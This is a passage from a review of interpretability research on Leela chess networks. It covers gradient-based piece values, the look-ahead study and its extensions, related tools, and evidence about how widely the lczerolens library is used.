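It then averages $r_t(b)$ over all positions with at least one such piece, and does the same for the opponent's pieces. An extra piece should raise the estimate if it is one's own and lower it if it is the opponent's, so the code subtracts the second average from the first. Finally it divides by the result for pawns:

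$$v_t = \frac{\bar r_t^{\text{own}} - \bar r_t^{\text{opp}}}{\bar r_{\text{pawn}}^{\text{own}} - \bar r_{\text{pawn}}^{\text{opp}}}$$

If knights averaged +0.03 for the player to move and −0.03 for the opponent, and pawns +0.01 and −0.01, the knight's value would be 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. The notebook produced these values:

| Piece | Textbook | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
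| Knight | 3 | 2.87 | 1.20 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.45 | 1.77 |
| Queen | 9 | 6.68 | 1.65 |
| King | – | 0.12 | −0.04 |

The weaker network's piece values are very close to the textbook values, except for the queen's. The stronger network's values are further from the textbook, with a bishop worth almost the same as a pawn and a queen worth less than a rook.

Dividing by the pawn's value could explain part of this. If the stronger network is unusually sensitive to pawns, the division shrinks all its other values by the same factor. The averages before scaling would show whether it is, but the notebook does not print them. Scaling cannot explain the queen's low value relative to the rook, though, because dividing both by the pawn's value leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio of queen to rook is 1.8 in the textbook values, 1.5 for the weaker network and 0.93 for the stronger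 one.

The stronger network may rely less on material and more on where the pieces stand, but the gradient is a poor test of this because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to a piece's entry. Suppose the network's estimate rises sharply as the queen's entry goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level up to 1. Removing the queen would greatly lower the estimate, yet the gradient at 1 is zero. If the estimate rises gently in a straight line with a pawn's entry, saliency will rank the pawn above the queen. A network whose estimate depends heavily on the queen, but doesn't change when her entry changes slightly, could also produce the low value in the table.

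The experiment's design adds further uncertainty. The gradients cover only the planes of the current position, but the network may also receive up to seven earlier positions, in which most of the pieces are on the same squares. Two networks that use this history differently will get different values even if they judge material alike. Each type of piece also has its own sample, since positions without queens can't be used to estimate the queen's value. The code draws its positions from a buffer of 10,000 rows instead of the whole dataset, so several may come from the same game. It reports no margins of error.

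A more direct measurement would remove a piece, run the network again and record how far the estimate falls. A board has at most 30 pieces other than kings, so 512 positions would need up to about 15,000 extra evaluations, which takes little compute for a network of this size. Some of the edited positions would be unlike those the network was trained on, and the piece would also have to be removed from the earlier boards. Integrated gradients, another method in tdhook, is a compromise that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as an empty board, to the real one. It would therefore register the queen in the example above, but it evaluates the network on inputs that contain fractions of pieces.

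The notebook shows that two networks of apparently the same size can respond very differently to small changes in the same inputs. The close match for the weaker network suggests that its gradients reflect material. Without a removal test, the values for the stronger network are weak evidence of how much a queen affects its evaluation.

### From interpretability to chess decisions

In June 2026 the lczerolens tutorials still included the piece values, the look-ahead study and "Automated Interpretability". By August Poupart had reorganised the library around evaluating and comparing moves. `LczeroModel` now only runs the network, and a new class, `LczeroEvaluator`, accepts ordinary python-chess boards, encodes the positions and interprets the outputs. lczerolens' *Evaluate positions and batches* shows that the new class also converts the policy into probabilities over legal moves only, so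 the illegal first choice from the walkthrough can no longer appear.

Other new functions need no neural network. In lczerolens' *Analyze chess evidence* notebook, Poupart counts material, lists the effects of a move and compares two legal moves from the same position. The positions after those two moves can both arise in a real game and share the same history, which gives them a practical advantage over the edited positions that researchers often use. The pair could serve as the clean and corrupted positions in a patching experiment, although the notebook does not use them for that.

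Search also has a larger role. lczerolens' *Run and replay search* introduces a simple search that records each simulation, so a user can replay the search without some of them. In the example, four simulations from the opening position select e2–e4, but replaying only the first and third selects a2–a3. The example uses a tiny artificial network, so the moves are meaningless, but the technique can show which simulations a decision depends on. Poupart notes that this search is not equivalent to lc0's. A separate adapter runs the official engine, but records only what the engine reports about the moves from the starting position.

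None of the new notebooks covers attribution or probing. Researchers can still attach their own tools, because the evaluator has separate `prepare` and `finish` steps that run before and after the network. In lczerolens' *Load models and encode inputs*, Poupart adds an entry to the dictionary between the two steps, and the evaluator keeps it. The documentation's front page now describes lczerolens as a library for "lc0 interoperability and chess-decision analysis". It does not mention interpretability or explain the change.

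## Other research on chess networks and the uptake of lczerolens

In June 2024, four months after the first release of lczerolens, Jenner and colleagues published evidence that a Leela network represents future moves and relies on them when choosing its current move. Poupart planned to reproduce the study in lczerolens so that others could extend it, but other researchers extended it using the study's own code.

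### Evidence that a Leela network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues ran a 15-layer Leela transformer on Lichess puzzles that have one winning line of three moves. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, it should contain some trace of the third move when given only the puzzle's starting position.

Easy puzzles would not test this, because a network can solve many of them with a simple rule such as taking an undefended queen. The researchers therefore filtered the puzzles with a weaker network. Cruz (2025) gives the thresholds in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The weaker network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5%, while Leela had to give each of the three moves at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply more than 70%, so that the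 reply was close to forced. About 22,000 puzzles met these conditions.

The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the corrupted positions for activation patching. They added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, and kept the changes that made Leela much less likely to choose the correct move. They then picked the one that least affected the weaker network's output. A patching effect should therefore reflect something in the position that Leela detects but the weaker network does not.

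In the early layers, patching has a large effect only at the square where the two positions differ. In the middle layers, patching the square where the third move will land also has a large effect, although no piece has moved there yet. Towards the end of the network, the large effect shifts to the square where the first move lands.

One attention head, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), seems to carry information between these two squares. The poster by Jenner and colleagues describes it as moving information "backward in time", from the target of the third move to the target of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, and zeroing only the one that links these two squares has an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move. Other heads follow the way a bishop, knight or rook moves, and help to compute the consequences of future moves.

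The probe, which reached 92% accuracy on the third move, works with pairs of squares. For squares $a$ and $b$ with activations $h_a$ and $h_b$, it computes a score

$$h_a^{\top} W h_b$$

where training sets the matrix $W$. It starts from the square where the correct first move lands, finds the square where the third move lands, and then finds the square the third move starts from. The probe is therefore given part of the solution, the first move's target square, and has to find the rest.

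Together these results show that the network represents the third move and uses it, but what kind of computation this involves is less clear. The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and suggests that the same evidence could come from a network that has memorised many tactical patterns, each several moves long, without learning a general procedure for working out consequences. Cruz, whose own results support look-ahead, could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The puzzles were also limited to positions that this network solves and a weaker one finds hard, so they can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

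Jenner and colleagues released their code as leela-interp. Its README links to the network as an ONNX file, the filtered puzzles, and the untrained network used for the probe's control, so others can repeat or vary the experiments with the same files.

### Poupart's draft reproduction

In December 2024 Poupart drafted a yp-edu blog post on the study. It explains attention patterns, probing and activation patching, then discusses reproducing the results with lczerolens. Its stated aim was to make the experiments easy to extend to other interpretability methods and networks.

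Poupart did not finish the post. In June 2026 it still had its original date, and the sections on attention patterns, probing, activation patching and other models each contained only the words "Empty for now". The post links to what Poupart calls a "drafty notebook", and the lczerolens documentation lists a tutorial named after the study. The listing is weak evidence of a finished reproduction, because the tutorial next to it, *Automated Interpretability*, loads two networks and then ends with a note to complete the tutorial.

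The library did have many of the necessary parts. The heatmap notebook already extracts this network's attention maps, so a user could display L12H12 by changing the layer and head numbers. Tdhook could do the patching. Matching the original conditions is harder. Jenner and colleagues used their fine-tuned copy of the network, while the post directs readers to Leela's public files and suggests a neighbouring checkpoint as a substitute. Different results could therefore come from the network or its input history rather than an error in the code.

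Poupart wrote the draft for the nnsight-based version of the library, so any experiments from that time would have needed at least some rewriting for version 0.4.

### Extensions built on leela-interp

Cruz extended the look-ahead study from three moves to five and seven. In the appendix, he describes his implementation as "heavily based" on leela-interp, and he cites neither lczerolens nor Poupart's paper on sparse autoencoders. The experiments took two days on one consumer graphics card.

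Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares where the moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out is therefore important for some kinds of tactic, but the network must handle others differently or use several components together.

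For longer lines, the square of the fifth move affects the output in most groups of puzzles, while the square of the seventh has little effect. The probe for the seventh move does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is much stronger for the third and fifth moves than for the seventh.

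He also looked for positions where the network's choice between two lines is close. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met his conditions. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network compares the two lines. These results come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also builds on leela-interp, and its acknowledgements credit the open release with making the research possible. It applies the look-ahead tests to 8,648 puzzles whose solutions the last layers override. The probe still finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on puzzles the network solves. Late layers seem to favour safe moves over sacrifices, and altering the activations to reduce that preference recovers 71.7% of the lost solutions. This tests the explanation of the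 error more strongly than a heatmap would, because it uses the explanation to correct the output.

For this kind of follow-up, leela-interp had a clear advantage over a general library. A researcher extending a result needs the same network, puzzles and corrupted positions, and leela-interp provided the network, the puzzles and the code to generate the corrupted positions. lczerolens would have been more useful for comparing networks, since it gives them a common interface, but little of that work has been done. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* all ran their causal experiments on the same Leela transformer, so it remains largely unknown whether look-ahead appears in Leela's convolutional networks, or how large a network has to be before it appears.

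### Tools written for other networks

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies a larger Leela transformer, BT4, using its own code, Leela-SAEs. It cites Poupart's sparse autoencoder paper as earlier work, which does not count as use of his library.

The method replaces the attention and the feed-forward network in every layer with sparse models that imitate them. Each sparse model has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active per square. In one position White can give mate at once with the queen on h7, but BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2 raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. The similar results are good evidence that this feature contributes to the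 error, though only in this one position, chosen as a case study. The paper also reports an example of look-ahead in BT4.

A newer library, chessformer_lens, is closer to lczerolens in purpose. Litman (2026) used it to make every figure in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The network studied there is Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Maia-3 takes the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, as an input. A researcher can therefore change the level of play without changing any weights, which avoids the difficulty of comparing separately trained networks.

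Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $m_l$ is the total absolute change from the heads in layer $l$, the average depth of the computation is

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_l l \, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

If layer 2 had a total of 3, layer 6 a total of 1 and the rest nothing, the average depth would be 3. For knight moves that attack both the king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest rating to the highest. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved between 0.52 and 0.55 layers. Growing confidence in good moves does not explain the shift, because the average for blunders also moved deeper while the network was making them less likely.

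In the post introducing chessformer_lens, Litman wrote that there was "no shared general infrastructure" for rigorous interpretability work with interactive visualisation of chessformers, the type of transformer that Monroe and colleagues describe. The post's examples of earlier work include the look-ahead study but not lczerolens.

The claim is narrow and, as written, mostly fair. lczerolens could draw attention maps for a Leela transformer, but the README in Ecosyste.ms still marked its main interactive demo as under construction. Maia-3 also does not fit the library's chess code, because it needs rating inputs that Leela's 112 planes lack and scores 4,352 possible moves, while lczerolens decodes 1,858. The claim would be wrong if it were about chess interpretability in general, since lczerolens had been public for more than two years.

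### Who uses lczerolens

A search of papers, theses, posts and public repositories found no independent study that used lczerolens. The only paper it found that cites the library is Poupart's own paper on tdhook. Students or hobbyists may have used lczerolens without publishing anything.

The project also appears small from its repository figures. In late 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 15 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 3 forks (copies under other accounts). Poupart had submitted 62 proposed code changes, and the only other contributor had submitted 3. Poupart had also opened all 33 issues (bug reports and requests). People who rely on a library usually report some problems with it, so the lack of issues from anyone else suggests that few outsiders used it heavily. Ecosyste.ms found no other packages or repositories that depended on lczerolens.

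It also counted 406 downloads in a month from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. That is far more than the library's 15 stars, but it is weak evidence of a sizeable audience. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate". Automated scripts can inflate them, and mirrors, which are copies of the whole index, can raise or lower them. PyPI Stats explains that active mirrors download each new release, so a package with frequent releases collects downloads even if nobody runs it. Ecosyste.ms recorded six lczerolens releases over the year.

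Other errors make the count too low. The installer keeps a local cache, so it may not download a package again. When run on Google Colab, the tutorial on automated interpretability copies the code from GitHub by default, so the PyPI figures omit those users. Even an exact count would not distinguish one person installing the library ten times from ten people installing it once, or show whether anyone had used it in a study.
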